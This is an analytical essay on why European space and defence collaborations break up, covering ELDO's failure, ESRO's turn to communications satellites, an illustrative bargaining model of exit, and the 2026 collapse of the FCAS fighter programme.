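By then Britain was leaving ELDO. It had threatened to leave in 1966 but stayed after winning concessions, mainly a cut in its share of the budget to 27 per cent. Krige and Russo cover this episode in their history of the European Space Agency. In April 1968 the British government announced that it would make no further financial commitments to ELDO. France, West Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands agreed to cover what Britain and Italy no longer paid, and began studies for a larger rocket. They abandoned the existing rocket after its last flight failed in November 1971.

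ELDO closed for other reasons too. France had decided to lead the next launcher itself, and Krige and Russo also note that the United States had cancelled a joint plan for a "space tug", a vehicle for moving between orbits. ELDO was to have built the European part. Britain wanted one European space agency instead of two.

### What besides strategy sank ELDO

ELDO's planned annual cost was close to ESRO's. ESRO's founders set a ceiling of $306 million for eight years, or about $38 million a year, and ELDO's first estimate works out at about $39 million a year over five years. It is therefore hard to argue that ELDO was simply too expensive from the start. When ESRO later ran short of money, it had to cut its programme drastically. It had planned seventeen successful satellites and space probes in eight years, but fewer than half as many reached orbit, and it abandoned its most important project,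 a large astronomical satellite. ELDO could not cut its programme in this way, because an incomplete rocket is useless.

ELDO's engineering was also harder than ESRO's. ESRO built satellites and had NASA launch them, whereas ELDO had to make stages built by different countries work as one rocket. ELDO's failures were also more visible, because a rocket that falls short of orbit has clearly failed, while a scientific satellite can still fly with fewer instruments than planned.

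ELDO also had no definite customers for its rocket and no programme of missions, whereas ESRO knew from the beginning what its satellites were for, and its scientists were waiting for the data. In 1964 ELDO's council tried to plan the next generation of launchers without knowing what they would carry. De Maria attributes much of the organisation's paralysis to this, since its members could not agree on a better rocket until somebody had decided what it was for.

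Most explanations attribute ELDO's failure mainly to management, since nobody had design authority over the whole rocket. Hermann Bondi, who ran ESRO from 1967 to 1971, called ELDO "a perfect machinery" for escalating costs. Amaldi had predicted in 1961 that stages built in different countries would be difficult to match, and that disputes would follow if they did not fit.

Weak management is a rival to the strategic explanation only if strategic value didn't cause it. In a paper published with Russo's work, Krige argues that governments kept control of the contracts largely because rockets had military value. This let each government decide how much knowledge to share with its partners, and it protected national firms in an industry that promised lucrative contracts. If he is right, much of the harm from strategic value came through the management structure, and an analyst who controls for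 management would remove part of the effect they are trying to measure.

Krige also gives a more ordinary reason for the same arrangement. Blue Streak was nearly finished, and British officials were already running the British contracts, so handing it over to a new office in another country would have made little sense. The arrangement also allowed work to continue while parliaments were still ratifying the convention. Even governments with no military secrets might have done the same. Ariane was no less strategic, but France was in charge of the programme. Its later history suggests that the structure mattered a great deal and that strategic value did not make a bad structure inevitable.

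Britain's withdrawal fits the strategic explanation least well. By 1968 Britain was getting its missiles from the United States. It left ELDO because it thought the rocket was poor value, while France stayed and paid more. Yugoslavia and Spain also left CERN for much the same reason. Strategic value explains much of why ELDO had such a weak centre and part of why its rockets failed, but it does not directly explain why Britain left.

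Another popular explanation, that politicians created ELDO against expert advice while scientists built CERN for the sake of science, leaves out the experts who supported ELDO. A West German expert committee that included engineers and industrialists unanimously recommended joining, and Italian engineers also came round to the idea. Krige gave some support to the ELDO half of this explanation in March 1993, when he described the organisation as a child of political parentage, but six months later he argued that this was far too crude.

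Historians have long cautioned that governments founded CERN, like ELDO, partly for political ends. The American physicist Isidor Rabi proposed a joint European laboratory at a UNESCO conference in 1950, when Washington wanted a stronger and more united Western Europe. Membership helped West Germany regain international respectability. A French diplomat, François de Rose, was among the laboratory's founders and later presided over its council. Since governments had political motives for both organisations, those motives cannot explain why CERN lasted and ELDO did not. CERN's physicists did, however, have a machine that they wanted and knew how to build, and ELDO's sponsors could not say the same with as much confidence.

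### When ESRO took on communications satellites

ESRO's purpose changed while its members, headquarters and voting rules stayed largely the same, so its earlier and later years can be compared. In 1961 the Belgians suggested that the new organisation leave room for communications satellites. The scientists and engineers planning its programme left none, and a draft of the convention from that July excluded commercial work altogether.

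This did not last. In 1965 an American satellite, Early Bird, showed that relaying telephone calls and television from orbit could be a business, and within two years ESRO's engineers were designing European communications satellites. They welcomed the work because they had been left with a service role. European space scientists had insisted that their own institutes build the instruments, fearing that a strong research staff at ESRO would dominate the field, as they thought might happen at CERN. When governments began to favour commercial satellites, ESRO therefore had hardly anyone to defend the science. At CERN, where physicists were central to the organisation, the move into fusion had failed.

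By 1970 the proposed communications programme had an estimated cost of $450 million, about 50% more than the spending ceiling ESRO's founders had set for its first eight years (in 1962 prices). The programme also intensified the dispute between France and Britain over whether to rely on American launchers, while West Germany was more interested in joining NASA's plans for a space shuttle. These three countries paid about three-quarters of the combined budgets of ESRO and ELDO, so no plan could go ahead until they agreed.

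Ministers met in Brussels in July and November 1970 but failed to agree both times. France then threatened to leave ESRO unless all its partners accepted the need for a European launcher. Britain, Switzerland and Sweden replied that if France persisted, they would threaten to leave too, which would have stopped the whole European space effort. The Dutch insisted that "unanimity cannot be commanded and participation cannot be compulsory".

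In December 1971 the members agreed on a solution based on the Dutch principle. Science would remain compulsory for everyone, and each state could choose which other programmes to pay for. All ten members except the Netherlands and Spain joined the first phase of the communications programme, with a budget of $100 million. The deal postponed a decision on the launcher, which a second agreement settled in 1973 by having France pay most of the cost.

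ESRO's worst crisis came just as it was moving from science to commercial satellites, which seems to support the strategic explanation. But members could leave freely after eight years, and that period was also ending, so a government with complaints had a strong reason to voice them in 1970. The programme was also getting much more expensive.

Some of the quarrels also predated the change of purpose. Spain threatened to leave over contracts in 1968, when ESRO's satellites were still scientific. That same year, Italy refused to help pay for two research satellites that had gone far over budget and on which its firms had very little work. Denmark gave notice over contracts in 1970. Governments had treated ESRO as a tool of industrial policy from its early years, so even its science always had more commercial value than CERN's.

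Strategic value explains France's threat better than it explains the others. France wanted independence from the United States, and it made the threat knowing that a European rocket would cost more than an American one. Without communications satellites to launch, the French case for a rocket would have been much weaker, and it is hard to imagine France risking the whole organisation for it. So the move into applications probably turned manageable disputes about contracts into a crisis that could have ended ESRO.

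Yet no member left ESRO, and eight states agreed at once to fund the commercial programme. Governments had to make the science programme compulsory because they feared that too few states would contribute voluntarily. Strategic value gave ESRO's members more reason to pay as well as more to fight about. After 1971, a member could decline a programme it disliked and stay for the others. ELDO had only its rocket, so a state that did not want it had little reason to stay.

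## Working out who gains by leaving

Technology consortia such as the rocket programme ELDO break up more often than basic-science collaborations such as CERN, even though CERN's members seem to have less reason to stay than ELDO's did. CERN publishes its physics, so a member could stop paying its subscription and still read the papers.

A small model helps to explain why they don't, and what changes when the product is a rocket or an aircraft. All its numbers are invented to show the direction of each factor's effect, and are not estimates for any real project.

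### Why states pay for science they could have free

Three states share a laboratory that costs 60, so each pays 20. The published results are worth 40 to each state, whether or not it is a member. Members also get membership benefits, such as access to the machine, which are worth m to each. For each state:

- staying yields 40 − 20 + m = 20 + m
- leaving yields 40

A state therefore stays only if m is more than 20, its share of the cost. The 40 doesn't affect the decision because the state gets it either way. Better physics gives a government no extra reason to stay, though it does give it a reason to hope that the other members will. Spain had few particle physicists, so its m was small, and it left.

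Leaving yields 40 only if the other two states carry on. Suppose m is zero and one state leaves. The remaining two pay 30 each and still gain 10 each. If a second state left, the last one would have to pay 60 for results worth 40 to it, so it would close the laboratory and everyone would get nothing. The second state therefore stays. Only one state can free-ride here, although each of the three would like to be that state. If there were 25 states, each valuing the results at 40, and the cost was still 60, 23 of them could leave before another departure would close the laboratory.

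The standard account of this problem comes from military alliances. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) imagined two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Big Atlantis values defence more and buys more of it. This gives Little Atlantis more protection than it would have paid for alone, so it buys none. If Little Atlantis spends some of its savings on extra defence, the result is less extreme, but Big Atlantis still pays more than its share, and the two together buy too little.

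Olson and Zeckhauser tested whether NATO members with larger economies spent a larger share of their national product on defence, using 1964 figures for fourteen members. The United States spent 9 per cent and Luxembourg 1.7 per cent. Across all fourteen, the rank correlation between the size of the economy and the share spent on defence was 0.49, which is statistically significant but far from perfect. Portugal had the second-smallest economy and the second-highest share. Olson and Zeckhauser mention that Portugal was using troops to suppress the independence movement in Angola, a national purpose unrelated to NATO. They argue that private benefits of this kind reduce free-riding, because a state will pay for something that it alone enjoys.

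*A simple and untraditional analysis of western alliance burden‐sharing* (Boyer, 1990) lists four assumptions behind the alliance model, including that allies decide what to contribute without consulting each other. CERN's members instead vote on a common budget and pay by a fixed scale, so a state that wants to free-ride can't just spend a little less each year. It has to leave or stop paying. Small members should be the most tempted to do so, since the laboratory can manage without them. Yugoslavia and Spain, the two that left CERN, fit this, as does Austria, which nearly left.

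Private benefits keep members in a laboratory only because a member that leaves loses them. A state that leaves a fighter programme, however, may be able to take the main private benefit with it.

### When a leaver can build a rival

Now suppose the three states are developing an aircraft. It still costs 60, but the sales and other returns, worth V in total, go only to those who build it. The partners share costs and returns equally. State A has the strongest industry, and if it left and built its own aircraft, it would win a share s of the market. For A:

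- staying yields V/3 − 20
- leaving yields sV − 60

A gains by leaving if V(s − 1/3) is more than 40. The 40 is the extra cost of building alone.

| A's market share if it leaves (s) | A gains by leaving if V is above | Equal shares suit everyone if V is between |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 240 | 60 and 240 |
| 0.6 | 150 | 60 and 150 |
| 0.9 | 71 | 60 and 71 |

High product value and winner-take-all returns make leaving more attractive in different ways. Going alone costs an extra 40 however valuable the product is. That is a large part of what is at stake at V = 100, but at V = 1,000 an extra four percentage points of the market would cover it. Winner-take-all returns raise s for the state that expects to lead. At s = 0.9, A would leave even a project barely worth its cost.

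The last column also has a lower limit. If V is below 60, the project costs more than it returns, and members with equal shares would do better to drop it. Exit is therefore likely both when members think the product is worth very little and when one of them thinks it is worth a great deal. Britain left ELDO because it saw poor value in the rocket. France left the five-nation fighter and built the Rafale. In the model these exits have opposite causes, and a rule that more value means more exits would not explain Britain's exit.

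This also suggests how to tell the two kinds of exit apart. A state that leaves a laboratory, or a rocket programme it doesn't want, does so to save money, while one that leaves to build a rival has to spend more than before, so it must expect a better return.

### Why everyone could still do better together

At V = 240 and s = 0.6, A would do better alone than with an equal share, but that gain is not enough to explain a breakup. If A left, the three would pay for two aircraft between them instead of one, and B and C would split the cost of the second and the remaining 40 per cent of the market.

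| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together, equal shares | 60 | 60 | 60 | 180 |
| A leaves | 84 | 18 | 18 | 120 |
| Together, A takes 44% of returns | 85.6 | 47.2 | 47.2 | 180 |

With costs still shared equally, A needs just over 43 per cent of the returns to match what it could earn alone. B and C would rather give A up to 68 per cent than see the consortium split. Any share between those two figures leaves all three better off than a split would.

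Splitting the returns equally would not work even if B and C let A join free, because A would receive 80, compared with 84 on its own. But A could pay 47 per cent of the cost and take 47 per cent of the returns, which would also satisfy the principle of fair return. The obstacle in this example is the demand for equal partnership when the members' industries are unequal.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) applies the same reasoning to war, asking why states fight when fighting destroys some of what they are fighting over. If two states are dividing $100, and either can go to war for $20 with an even chance of winning everything, war is worth $30 to each. Any split that gives both more than $30 is better for both than war. If they fight anyway, something must have stopped them from finding or keeping such a deal, since wanting the $100 is not enough to explain the war. A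 consortium's breakup needs the same kind of explanation, because the cost of the second aircraft is wasted.

High value makes such a deal harder to find. The saving from staying together is 60 whatever V is, as long as B and C would otherwise build a rival. That leaves a range of 25 percentage points for A's share when V is 240, but only 2.5 points when V is 2,400, so the partners have to agree much more exactly on what A deserves.

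Winner-take-all returns can shrink the saving from staying together. At V = 240 and s = 0.9, a rival would cost B and C 60 and win them only 24 in sales, so they would not build one. If outside suppliers took those sales instead, a split would lose the three partners only 24 in total. A could demand at least 73 per cent of the returns, and B and C would gain at most 12 each from keeping A in. They would have little reason to try to preserve the partnership, and their parliaments might object to paying two-thirds of the cost for about a quarter of the returns.

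### Why the deal can fail

Leadership is the most obvious example of something partners cannot divide, because only one firm can have design authority over a wing or a flight-control system. Fearon accepts that an indivisible prize could in principle cause a war, but doubts that many prizes are indivisible, since states can pay compensation, make a concession on another issue or take turns. He cites reports that Mafia families avoided fights over construction contracts by drawing lots. In the dispute over the Spanish throne before the Franco-Prussian War, the two candidates could in theory have reigned in alternate years. Nobody seems to have suggested this, and Fearon thinks domestic politics would have made it unworkable.

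Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that even when a prize can't be divided, there are agreements both sides would prefer to fighting, and the difficulty is getting both sides to keep them. A firm that gives up leadership of one aircraft in return for leadership of the next has to believe that there will be a next one and that a future government will honour the promise. So whether a project breaks up depends more on whether the loser can get something of similar value soon enough to trust the promise than on whether two firms both want design authority.

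Partners find it hardest to trust each other when the project itself changes how much each needs the others. Suppose they agree to give A 44 per cent. Once half the money is spent, 10 from each state, A has learned enough from its partners to finish alone for another 30 and win 80 per cent of the market. Leaving is now worth 192 − 30 = 162 to A, while the original deal would bring it about 96 after its remaining payments, so A has a strong reason to reopen the deal. To keep A in, B and C would have to accept at most 14 each over the whole project, after all their costs. They would have got 18 each if A had left at the start. If B and C foresee this, they may refuse to begin, even though a deal that held would make all three better off.

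This resembles Fearon's account of strategic territory. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands near Leningrad, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to press for more. Fearon suggests that Stalin's inability to promise that he wouldn't may have contributed to a war that both sides wanted to avoid. Handing over know-how also strengthens the other side in the next negotiation, and know-how is harder to take back than an island.

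In the example, A could make joining worthwhile for B and C by paying each of them a little over 4 in advance, and A would still gain a great deal. But a consortium has nothing to sell in its early years, so the payment has to be in cash, and a government would have to tell its parliament that it was buying the right to mistreat its partners later. The partners can also protect themselves by sharing less, which is part of Krige's explanation for ELDO's separate national contracts.

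The speed of the transfer matters too. In Powell's analysis, bargains break down when a large shift in power happens quickly. If A learns slowly, the partners can adjust its share each year to keep it close to what A could get elsewhere. Handing over a complete design at once leaves them no time to adjust.

Hidden information is another obstacle. A might believe it would win 60 per cent of the market alone, while B and C expect it to win 55. This difference hardly matters at V = 240, because the range of acceptable deals is wide, but it rules out any deal at V = 2,400, where A would insist on at least 58.3 per cent of the returns and its partners would offer no more than 55.8. In general, no deal is possible when the two estimates differ by more than 60/V. The gap could be very large in a winner-take-all contest, since A and its partners might each expect to win nearly everything.

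Partners may not be able to work out who would gain by leaving just by sharing information because, as Fearon argues, each side has a reason to mislead the other. A state that exaggerates what it could do alone may get a larger share. In 1967 France's defence minister made stronger claims for Dassault's swing-wing aircraft in public than he did in private to Denis Healey, his British counterpart. Being honest can also mean giving away an advantage. Before their war with Russia in 1904, the Japanese could not have explained why they expected to do well without revealing their plans. A firm with a better engine design has a similar problem, because explaining its advantage would mean revealing the design.

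This explanation has limits. Fearon admits that he knows of no clear case in which leaders in a crisis concluded from an opponent's toughness that it must be militarily stronger than they had thought. The difficulty of judging a complicated situation may cause more disagreement than secrets do. That seems likely in engineering. ELDO's founders, for example, had little basis for their cost estimate and no particular secret to protect. Powell adds that hidden information explains long conflicts poorly, because after a few years each side knows the other quite well. The same doubt applies to partners who have quarrelled over an aircraft for most of a decade.

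Bargaining can be harder when a project is expected to last a long time. Many theorists had argued that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, since each can punish the other for cheating. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), Fearon points out that they first have to agree on terms, and that a state has more reason to hold out for good terms if it will live with them for decades. This fits the early exits from aircraft projects, where partners were negotiating terms that would shape their industries for a generation. Fearon's evidence is suggestive at best, because it consists of broad comparisons, such as between long territorial disputes and quick short-term agreements.

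He also identifies an opposing pressure. A state that holds out too long in talks among several may find that the others have gone ahead without it. France and Germany used this threat against Britain during talks on the Single European Act in the 1980s. The threat works only if the others can manage alone. It doesn't exist in a two-country project, and in a larger one it has little effect on a state whose technology the others need.

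The analysis so far treats each state as a single actor, which can be seriously misleading. If V = 100 and s = 0.5, A would lose 10 by going alone, selling 50 and paying 60, but gain about 13 in the consortium. But if taxpayers fund the development and A's aircraft firm keeps the sales, the firm prefers sales of 50 alone to 33 in the consortium and will lobby to leave. In his work on war, Fearon sets aside similar cases, in which leaders may enjoy the benefits while others bear the costs, though he considers them very important in practice. They are probably at least as important in consortia. Some in Whitehall suspected, for example, that Dassault's interests lay behind the French withdrawal of 1967.

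### When a partner's gain counts as a loss

So far A has cared only about its own return. Joseph Grieco, a political scientist, has argued since the 1980s that states also fear their partners gaining more than they do, and that this often prevents cooperation even when everyone would benefit. *Partners and rivals* (Tucker, 1991) applied a similar idea to advanced technology. In its model, the stronger partner weighs its gains from cooperation against its loss of position relative to the weaker one.

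To add this to the example, subtract from each state's gain k times the average gain of its two partners. If k is 0, a state ignores its partners' gains. If k is 1, a gain of 10 for both partners hurts it as much as losing 10 itself. Adding up all three states, everything shrinks by the factor (1 − k), including the benefit of staying together:

surplus from staying together = (1 − k) × 60

At V = 240 and s = 0.6, with costs still shared equally, the range of workable deals narrows as follows:

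| k | Surplus | Lowest share A accepts | Highest share B and C offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 43% | 68% |
| 0.25 | 45 | 46% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 30 | 48% | 58% |
| 1 | 0 | 52% | 52% |

At k = 1 no deal can make everyone better off, because one state's gain is always another's loss. When k is lower, concern about relative gains makes agreement harder but doesn't rule it out. At k = 0.5 the three can still agree if A gets 50 per cent, but a disagreement over A's market prospects that was harmless before could now prevent a deal.

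A k of 1 is also an extreme assumption. Suppose a state values its own gain but subtracts h times the gap between its partners' average gain and its own. It then makes the same choices as a state in the model with k = h/(1 + h), which is always below 1. A state that cares three times as much about the gap as about its own gain has a k of 0.75, and a quarter of the surplus remains. Concern about falling behind would not destroy the partnership by itself if the partners could divide the returns freely and trust the result.

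*Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal, 1991) challenged Grieco's claim, finding that relative gains do obstruct cooperation between two states but matter much less as the number of competitors grows. The effect doesn't appear in the three-state model because all three states are partners. If a fourth state stays outside and gains nothing either way, each partner compares itself with three others and pulls ahead of one of them by cooperating. Even at k = 1, a third of the surplus remains, and a second outsider would raise that to half. Partners who worry about a common rival therefore have an extra reason to help each other.

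If rivalry between two states were decisive, projects with only two partners should do especially badly. The Anglo-French swing-wing aircraft did badly, but Symphonie, Jaguar and Concorde all survived with two partners. These cases are too few to refute the idea, and in each of them both governments also had other states to worry about.

In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, Powell (1991) attributed states' concern about relative gains to the constraints they face rather than to a fixed preference. In the model, k should therefore be high when a partner could later use its gains to do harm, and low when it could not.

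Grieco replied to Powell and Snidal in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993), which also includes their responses. He objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument, and that Powell's model, though constructive, left out other reasons states might care about relative gains. Snidal responded with a further proof that his result about the number of states did not depend on the disputed assumptions. Powell defended the value of working with different assumptions about what states want and what constrains them.

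In a 1998 article, Fearon argues that relative gains normally block a deal only when states cannot promise not to use an advantage from it to extract more later, and also cannot divide the gains in a way that keeps their bargaining power in balance. He complains that realists had not explained when the second condition holds. Grieco had answered that states do sometimes receive unequal gains, and that it is implausible to expect them to bargain the problem away as a matter of course. That is a fair description of many negotiations, but it means that the relative-gains problem usually blocks a deal only in combination with one of the other obstacles. Fearon allows one exception, in which states that strongly dislike risk and cannot tell who will gain more may prefer no deal.

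The useful evidence about a proposed consortium is therefore what a partner could do with its gains. The British Foreign Secretary's alarm about French military rockets was this kind of worry, even though Britain and France were allies. A physicist's published measurement gives a partner nothing comparable. A government may want a fair share of contracts from either kind of project, but it has little reason to fear what its partner gains from the physics.

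## Disputes over design leadership, work and know-how: fighter aircraft

Partners in a fighter programme have reason to fear what the others gain, because a firm that helps design one aircraft learns how to design the next. The clearest recent case is the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), in which France, Germany and Spain planned a common successor to the French Rafale and the Eurofighter. They gave up the fighter in June 2026 after nine years of work, without building a prototype.

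### From launch to collapse

Emmanuel Macron and Angela Merkel launched FCAS in Paris on 13 July 2017. Noll (2026), in *Failed joint jet project spotlights Europe's defense dilemma*, describes it as a response to Brexit and to Donald Trump's election. France would lead on the aircraft, which was paired with a joint battle tank project led by Germany. Spain joined in 2019. According to Tran (2026), in *From Fighter to Cloud*, the three countries' chiefs of defence staff signed a common statement of what the system had to do, and their ministers followed with a letter of intent that February.

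The plan covered a fighter, its engine, drones to fly alongside it, and a "combat cloud", a secure network linking aircraft, drones and sensors. Dassault would lead on the fighter, and Airbus, the European aerospace group that represented both Germany and Spain, would lead on the drones. *Why the Franco-German FCAS fighter jet project failed* (Müller and Issel, 2026) says this division was meant to reflect what each company did best. But Airbus was also Dassault's main partner on the fighter, and most of the trouble started in that partnership.

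The governments paid in phases. The French Dispatch's *The Death of FCAS*, a newsletter article that largely blames Germany and Airbus for the collapse, puts the first phase, in 2020, at about €155 million and the second, signed at the end of 2022, at €3.2 billion. RUSI's *FCAS*, an analysis by a London defence institute, reports that for the second phase, leaders had to intervene before the companies would agree on workshare and access to each other's existing intellectual property.

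The next phase was to include building and flying a prototype. In mid-2025 Dassault complained that it did not have enough control over the fighter project it was leading. Neither company submitted the bids required for the new phase. Ministers and officials tried to settle the dispute over the summer and autumn but failed, then passed it up to Macron and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz. A joint statement was due by Christmas but never appeared.

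In February 2026 Merz said on a podcast that France needed an aircraft that could carry nuclear weapons and fly from a carrier, and that Germany currently did not. Macron's office answered that French nuclear deterrence had been among the requirements from the outset, according to AFP reports in Space Daily's *Airbus says will back two new European fighter jets 'if clients request'* (2026). Guillaume Faury, who runs Airbus, then offered to build two fighters if the governments wanted them. In March Éric Trappier, Dassault's chief executive, told *Le Monde* that Airbus no longer wanted to work with his company. French and German leaders tried to broker a compromise that month, and another attempt failed in mid-April. They had little time to settle the matter because the new phase was due to start in October.

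Merz and Macron discussed the fighter at a summit in Montenegro in early June and concluded that they could not break the deadlock. The decision became public on 8 June. Accounts differ on which side ended the project. Tran writes that Germany pulled out, while Dagens PS's *Tyskland och Spanien förhandlar om stridsflyg*, a Swedish report, says the quarrel over leadership drove France out. Rinke, citing German officials, writes that the two leaders agreed to stop. Germany seems to have taken the last step, but it did so after a French company had asked for different terms and German industry had lobbied against granting them.

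### What the partners have done since

France quickly began national work on the most time-critical parts of the fighter, starting in July, according to Defence24's *France buries FCAS and moves alone on Rafale’s successor* (2026). It plans to start a prototype phase in 2027 and full development in 2029. The defence ministry wants to raise the value of contracts it can sign under the FCAS budget heading from €1.2 billion in 2026 to €2.74 billion in 2027, according to UA.News' *France plans to begin NGF fighter development in 2029* (2026). Defense News' *France to go it alone on next-gen combat aircraft after FCAS collapse* (2026) reports that Jérôme Bellanger, the head of the French air force, told a parliamentary committee in October that the aircraft had to be flying conventional missions by 2040 to be ready for France's next nuclear missile. He added that France might still cooperate with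 others, but only if the aircraft's existence did not depend on it.

It is unclear whether France can afford to develop a fighter alone. Trappier says a new one would cost well below €50 billion, but his company would build it. Renaud Bellais, a French defence economist, told *Le Monde* that the country lacked the funds. If FCAS had cost €100 billion and France had paid a third, it would have spent about €33 billion on the fighter, drones and cloud together. The €50 billion and €100 billion figures are rough and may not cover the same things. Still, unless the fighter costs much less than Trappier's ceiling, France will probably get less than it would have from FCAS and pay more than its share of that programme.

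Germany had no such fallback. It has not developed a fighter and its engine outside a multinational project since 1945, and its defence minister, Boris Pistorius, accepts that German industry cannot manage one alone. He expects a decision on a partnership by the end of March 2027, according to AviationPros' *Germany's Pistorius Wants Fighter Jet Partnership Decision by March* (2026). One option is to join GCAP, the British-Italian-Japanese fighter programme. Italy has proposed that Germany start as an observer (El Español, *Italia reitera su apoyo a Alemania para que se integre*, 2026). The other option is for Airbus to develop an aircraft with different European partners, most likely Spain and perhaps Saab, the Swedish maker of the Gripen.

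The German government has wavered between joining GCAP and working with Sweden and Spain. In October Linnemann (2026), in *Schweden oder Briten*, reported on a defence ministry paper said to favour Sweden and Spain. On 30 November Merz discussed GCAP in Rome and called it one of two alternatives, according to Yeni Şafak's *Merz says Germany, Italy will discuss sixth-generation fighter jet program* (2026). A week earlier the works council at Airbus's military aircraft plant at Manching, in Bavaria, had urged the government to reject GCAP and start a national fighter. The council, whose members' jobs depend on the decision, claimed that a prototype could fly by 2032, according to Sözcü's *Avrupa'da işler karıştı* (2026).

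Spain lost its place in the project although it was not a main party to the dispute. Within days, six Spanish defence companies offered to work on a replacement, as AFP reported in Space War's *Spanish firms ready to build new fighter jet after failed project*. By November Airbus was working with the Spanish government on plans for a fighter that the air force wants in the early 2040s, according to El Español's *Airbus revela que trabaja con Defensa en un nuevo proyecto de caza* (2026). The Spanish government was also negotiating with Germany, with an election due on 29 November.

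The combat cloud survives. *Espanya continuarà creant un núvol de combat aeri* (Fernández, 2026) reported in June that Spain would keep working on it. At a joint cabinet meeting at Brühl on 17 July, France and Germany agreed to develop a common standard to let all their combat aircraft and drones work together, according to Boursorama's *Berlin et Paris resserrent les rangs après l'échec du Scaf* (2026). Merz said there that the cloud would continue "in a different format", as Fakti's *Merz* reports. The French Dispatch dismisses this as a fig leaf. Before the collapse, RUSI's analysts had also doubted that joint work on drones and software would survive in any detail once each side had its own fighter.

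### The French departures of 1967 and 1985

France had left joint fighter projects twice before, and each time Dassault already had an alternative. In 1967 it was Dassault's own swing-wing prototype, which flew later that year but never went into production. The 1967 withdrawal is the weaker precedent because France may really have left over cost.

The 1985 departure looks much more like FCAS. In the five-nation fighter talks, France wanted a lighter aircraft than its partners did, wanted it to be able to fly from carriers, and wanted Dassault to lead the design. Dassault was already building a demonstrator, which flew in July 1986, a year after France left, and led to the Rafale. The other four countries stayed together, partly because none was as ready to go ahead alone.

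In both 1985 and 2026, one partner could build the aircraft alone, and its firm had more to lose from collaborating than from a split. Dassault would get all the work on a French fighter instead of part of the work on a European one, keep its methods to itself, and be able to sell the aircraft abroad without a partner's consent. French taxpayers would bear most of the extra cost.

All these cases involve Dassault, so the pattern could be specific to that firm. France stayed in the Anglo-French Jaguar programme, whose original French partner was a different company, Breguet. Dassault can also work with foreign partners when it is in charge. It led several European countries in building the Neuron, an experimental combat drone that first flew in 2012. Boursorama's *Super Rafale* (2026) reports that Trappier drew the same distinction in August 2026, saying that Dassault does not develop aircraft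 jointly with other countries but will offer to cooperate.

The joint tank project suggests that the pattern is wider. There, the strong company with an alternative is German. Rheinmetall joined the project with Berlin's backing, which changed a balance that the French thought they had agreed on. In 2022 it unveiled its own tank, the Panther, which Noll describes as close to winning a large Italian order. By June 2026 Rheinmetall's chief executive was saying that Paris might cut its funding for the joint tank. This case is only partial support, because the project has not ended and the French and German armies also want different tanks.

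### How a shared design becomes a dispute

#### Why nobody can halve design authority

The parts of a fighter depend on one another. A heavier engine shifts the aircraft's balance, so the wing may have to move, and that affects the flight-control software. When the engineers responsible for these parts disagree, somebody has to decide whose design changes. Two firms cannot split that decision the way they can split its cost.

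Airbus said it accepted Dassault as prime contractor, the firm in charge of the fighter, but it wanted "interdependency", while Dassault wanted Airbus to be a subcontractor. Up in the Sky's *Europese straaljager lijkt uiteen te vallen* (2026) reports that the two companies disagreed on what the role entailed, including the choice of suppliers. A lead firm that cannot choose or replace its suppliers is responsible for delays it has little power to prevent.

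Spain's entry probably made this harder. France and Germany had agreed in 2017 to split responsibilities equally under French leadership. With three countries each due a third of the work and Airbus representing two of them, Dassault was leading the fighter with only a third of the work. It asked for 51 per cent of the prototype phase. Here is what that would have meant if each country had gone on paying a third of the cost and Germany and Spain had divided the rest of the work equally:

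| | Share of work before | Share of work after | Return coefficient after |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 33.3% | 51% | 1.53 |
| Germany | 33.3% | 24.5% | 0.74 |
| Spain | 33.3% | 24.5% | 0.74 |

Germany and Spain would each have lost about a quarter of their work, leaving their return coefficients about as low as Italy's had been in ESRO. They could have asked to pay less, but France was short of money and would have struggled to contribute more.

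The 2017 bargain gave France the lead on the fighter and, in return, gave Germany the lead on the tank and Airbus the lead on the drones. This compensation was still on offer in 2026, but the tank was worth less to Germany, so Germany had less reason to make concessions to Dassault. RUSI's analysts explain that German politicians had been willing to compromise on the aircraft because their tank industry needed the joint programme to survive. After 2022 that industry had its strongest growth in decades and no longer needed the help.

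#### How sharing know-how creates a competitor

The companies fought over access to the intellectual property each already owned when the project began, such as Dassault's methods for designing a flight-control system, and over ownership of what they would develop together. The political intervention before the second phase had produced an agreement on access, but the companies kept arguing about it.

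Fiott (2026), in a March policy brief for a Brussels university centre, sets out both sides. Dassault has the "crown jewels", the technology to develop a combat aircraft from start to finish, and saw no reason to transfer it. The French feared that Germany had joined to learn how to build fighters alone. Germany and Airbus replied that Dassault wanted German money without giving Germany any control or sharing any technology.

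Both fears were reasonable, and easing one tends to worsen the other. To do serious work on a wing, a firm needs the drawings, the test data behind the design and the reasons earlier versions failed. A contract can restrict what the firm does with the documents, but it is much harder to stop engineers who have designed one flight-control system from using that experience to design another. Yet if Dassault keeps such work for itself, Germany gets an aircraft that, for perhaps forty years, it cannot modify without French help.

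German industry gave the French some grounds for suspicion. In November 2025, before FCAS ended, it revealed a structure for keeping German fighter work together if the project failed. The French Dispatch treats such preparations as a sign that Germany had planned the break. They could equally have been a precaution, since Dassault and the French government also had an alternative. Germany was still some way from being able to use its own fallback. Airbus in Germany has long experience with parts of the Eurofighter, but RUSI's analysts doubt that it could develop a whole aircraft, and no German company makes complete fighter engines. A German competitor was more likely to appear in the generation of fighters after FCAS. That is a long way off for a politician, but Dassault, a family firm that has built fighters since the 1940s, may plan that far ahead.

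Bellanger told the committee that the years spent on FCAS had not been wasted, and mentioned progress on stealth, connectivity and the cloud. France intends to use that work in its national fighter.

#### Why equal shares clash with unequal skills

As an invented example, suppose building an aircraft takes ten packages of work. Each package costs an experienced firm 10 and a firm that has never done such work 13. The aircraft costs 100 if the experienced firm does everything and 115 if each firm does half.

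The extra 15 pays for the second firm to learn. Its government may consider this good value because it gets a more capable industry as well as the aircraft. But if costs are shared equally, the experienced firm's government pays 7.5 of the 15, helping to train a future competitor. When the firms' skills differ, fair return therefore feels unfair to both sides. The experienced firm's government pays for work that its own firm could do more cheaply, while the other government, if it gives up the work, helps fund a lead that its firm will never close.

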